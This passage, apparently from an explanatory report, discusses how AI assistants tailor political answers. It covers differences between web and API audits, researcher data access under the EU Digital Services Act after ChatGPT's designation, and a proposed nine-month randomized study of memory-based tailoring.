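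The difference between an assistant's web version and its API can be larger for sources. The Decoder describes a study in which two conservative German news sites, welt.de and bild.de, supplied about 13 per cent of the references in ChatGPT's web version but 2 per cent of those from the API. Both sites belong to Axel Springer, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI. An audit through the API would have missed most of this slant, which ordinary users could see. For product recommendations, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) reports that Gemini displayed 661 different websites through the API but only 376 in the app, while ChatGPT displayed slightly more in the app. *Dual Standards* compares responses to sensitive statements. By one model judge's ratings, the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini each moderated 18 per cent of them, compared with 13 per cent for ChatGPT and 9 per cent for Gemini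 through the API.

API tests are still useful for finding out why a model tailors its answers, because researchers can change one input at a time. But they are a poor guide to how much tailoring users encounter. To measure that, researchers need to test the app. Wang and colleagues have released a free tool that does this by sending questions through the ordinary web pages.

### Data access in the European Union

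Outsiders can't see which memories an assistant used for an answer or which version of a model a user got. The companies can, and European law may soon make OpenAI share some of this information. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to elections.

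Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe two ways researchers can get data under the Digital Services Act. Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. This helps with studying public posts, but nearly all conversations with an assistant are private. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request other data if they need it to study systemic risks or to check what a company is doing about them. AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites.

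The most useful data for studying tailoring would be records of which memories ChatGPT used in political answers, along with paired answers that OpenAI generated with and without those memories. It is unclear whether researchers could get this data, because the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and many answers involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not yet decided whether it does.

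The rules have other limits. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), the data is for research on risks in the EU, so a study of American voters would not qualify on its own. Researchers must also consider whether public data would be enough before they apply for vetting, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The European focus does have an advantage, because research on feeds has largely neglected countries with many parties, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the Act to study them.

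### A study that could settle the dispute

To decide between the main positions, a study would have to follow the same people for months and record what they see, do and think. Albert and colleagues found that studies of recommenders looked for filter bubbles in all three. A study that covers only one can't show whether a change in one leads to a change in another.

One possible design would randomly assign people to three groups for nine months:

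- The memory group uses an assistant as usual, with memory on.
- The plain group uses the same assistant, but it can't draw on memory when it answers political questions.
- The search group takes political questions to an ordinary search engine with AI summaries hidden.

Comparing the memory and plain groups would show the effect of tailoring. Comparing the plain and search groups would show the effect of getting composed answers, including any slant that everybody gets. The plain group should keep memory for everything else, because people might use an assistant less if it forgot their work and diet. Some participants should be new to assistants, because personalisation may already have influenced long-standing users.

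Each month, an extension would send a fixed set of political questions through the accounts of the memory and plain groups, repeating them to get a baseline. Participants would also donate their own political questions and the answers they got, and researchers would send the same questions from an account with no history. In all three groups, browsing records would show what else people read. Surveys would ask for their opinions, how sure they were and the best arguments against their view. The last question matters because Dale might still support tariffs at 70 out of 100 but no longer be able to explain why anyone opposes them. Weekly tests from an account with no history would show when the model itself had changed.

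The study would have to be large, because any effect on opinions could be smaller than the effect on answers. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations with a single survey would take about 6,280 people per group. If the researchers also survey opinions at the start, and these correlate at 0.8 with opinions at the end, about 2,260 per group are enough. If a quarter drop out, the researchers would need to recruit about 9,000 people in total, more than in the experiment on X but fewer than in the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources. If they then found no difference, they could rule out effects larger than about 0.035 standard deviations.

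The positions predict different results:

| Position | Memory group compared with plain group | Plain group compared with search group |
|---|---|---|
| The bubble tightens | Meets fewer opposing arguments, by a margin that grows, and becomes surer of its views | Meets fewer opposing arguments, because it reads one answer instead of several pages |
| The fears are exaggerated | Gets slightly different answers, but its overall reading and opinions hardly differ | Hardly differs in overall reading or opinions |
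| Assistants bring people together | Hardly differs | People with opposing politics read more of the same claims and move closer together |

People who say that nobody can tell yet whether the findings carry over don't predict a result, but the study would test their main premise, that the lack of an agreed measure prevents an answer. The researchers would score every answer by source, by claim and by share of words. If all three scores ranked the groups in the same order, the lack of an agreed measure would matter less than it seems to now.

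The hardest part of such an experiment is arranging a control group whose answers are not tailored. Without a company's help, researchers could use a browser extension to send political questions to a temporary chat that has no access to memory, but the extension would have to recognise which questions were political, and users would notice the change. A company could make the change unobtrusively, but outsiders would have to trust it to run the experiment properly. The Digital Services Act would not remove this difficulty, because Article 40 lets researchers request data but does not require a company to run an experiment for them.
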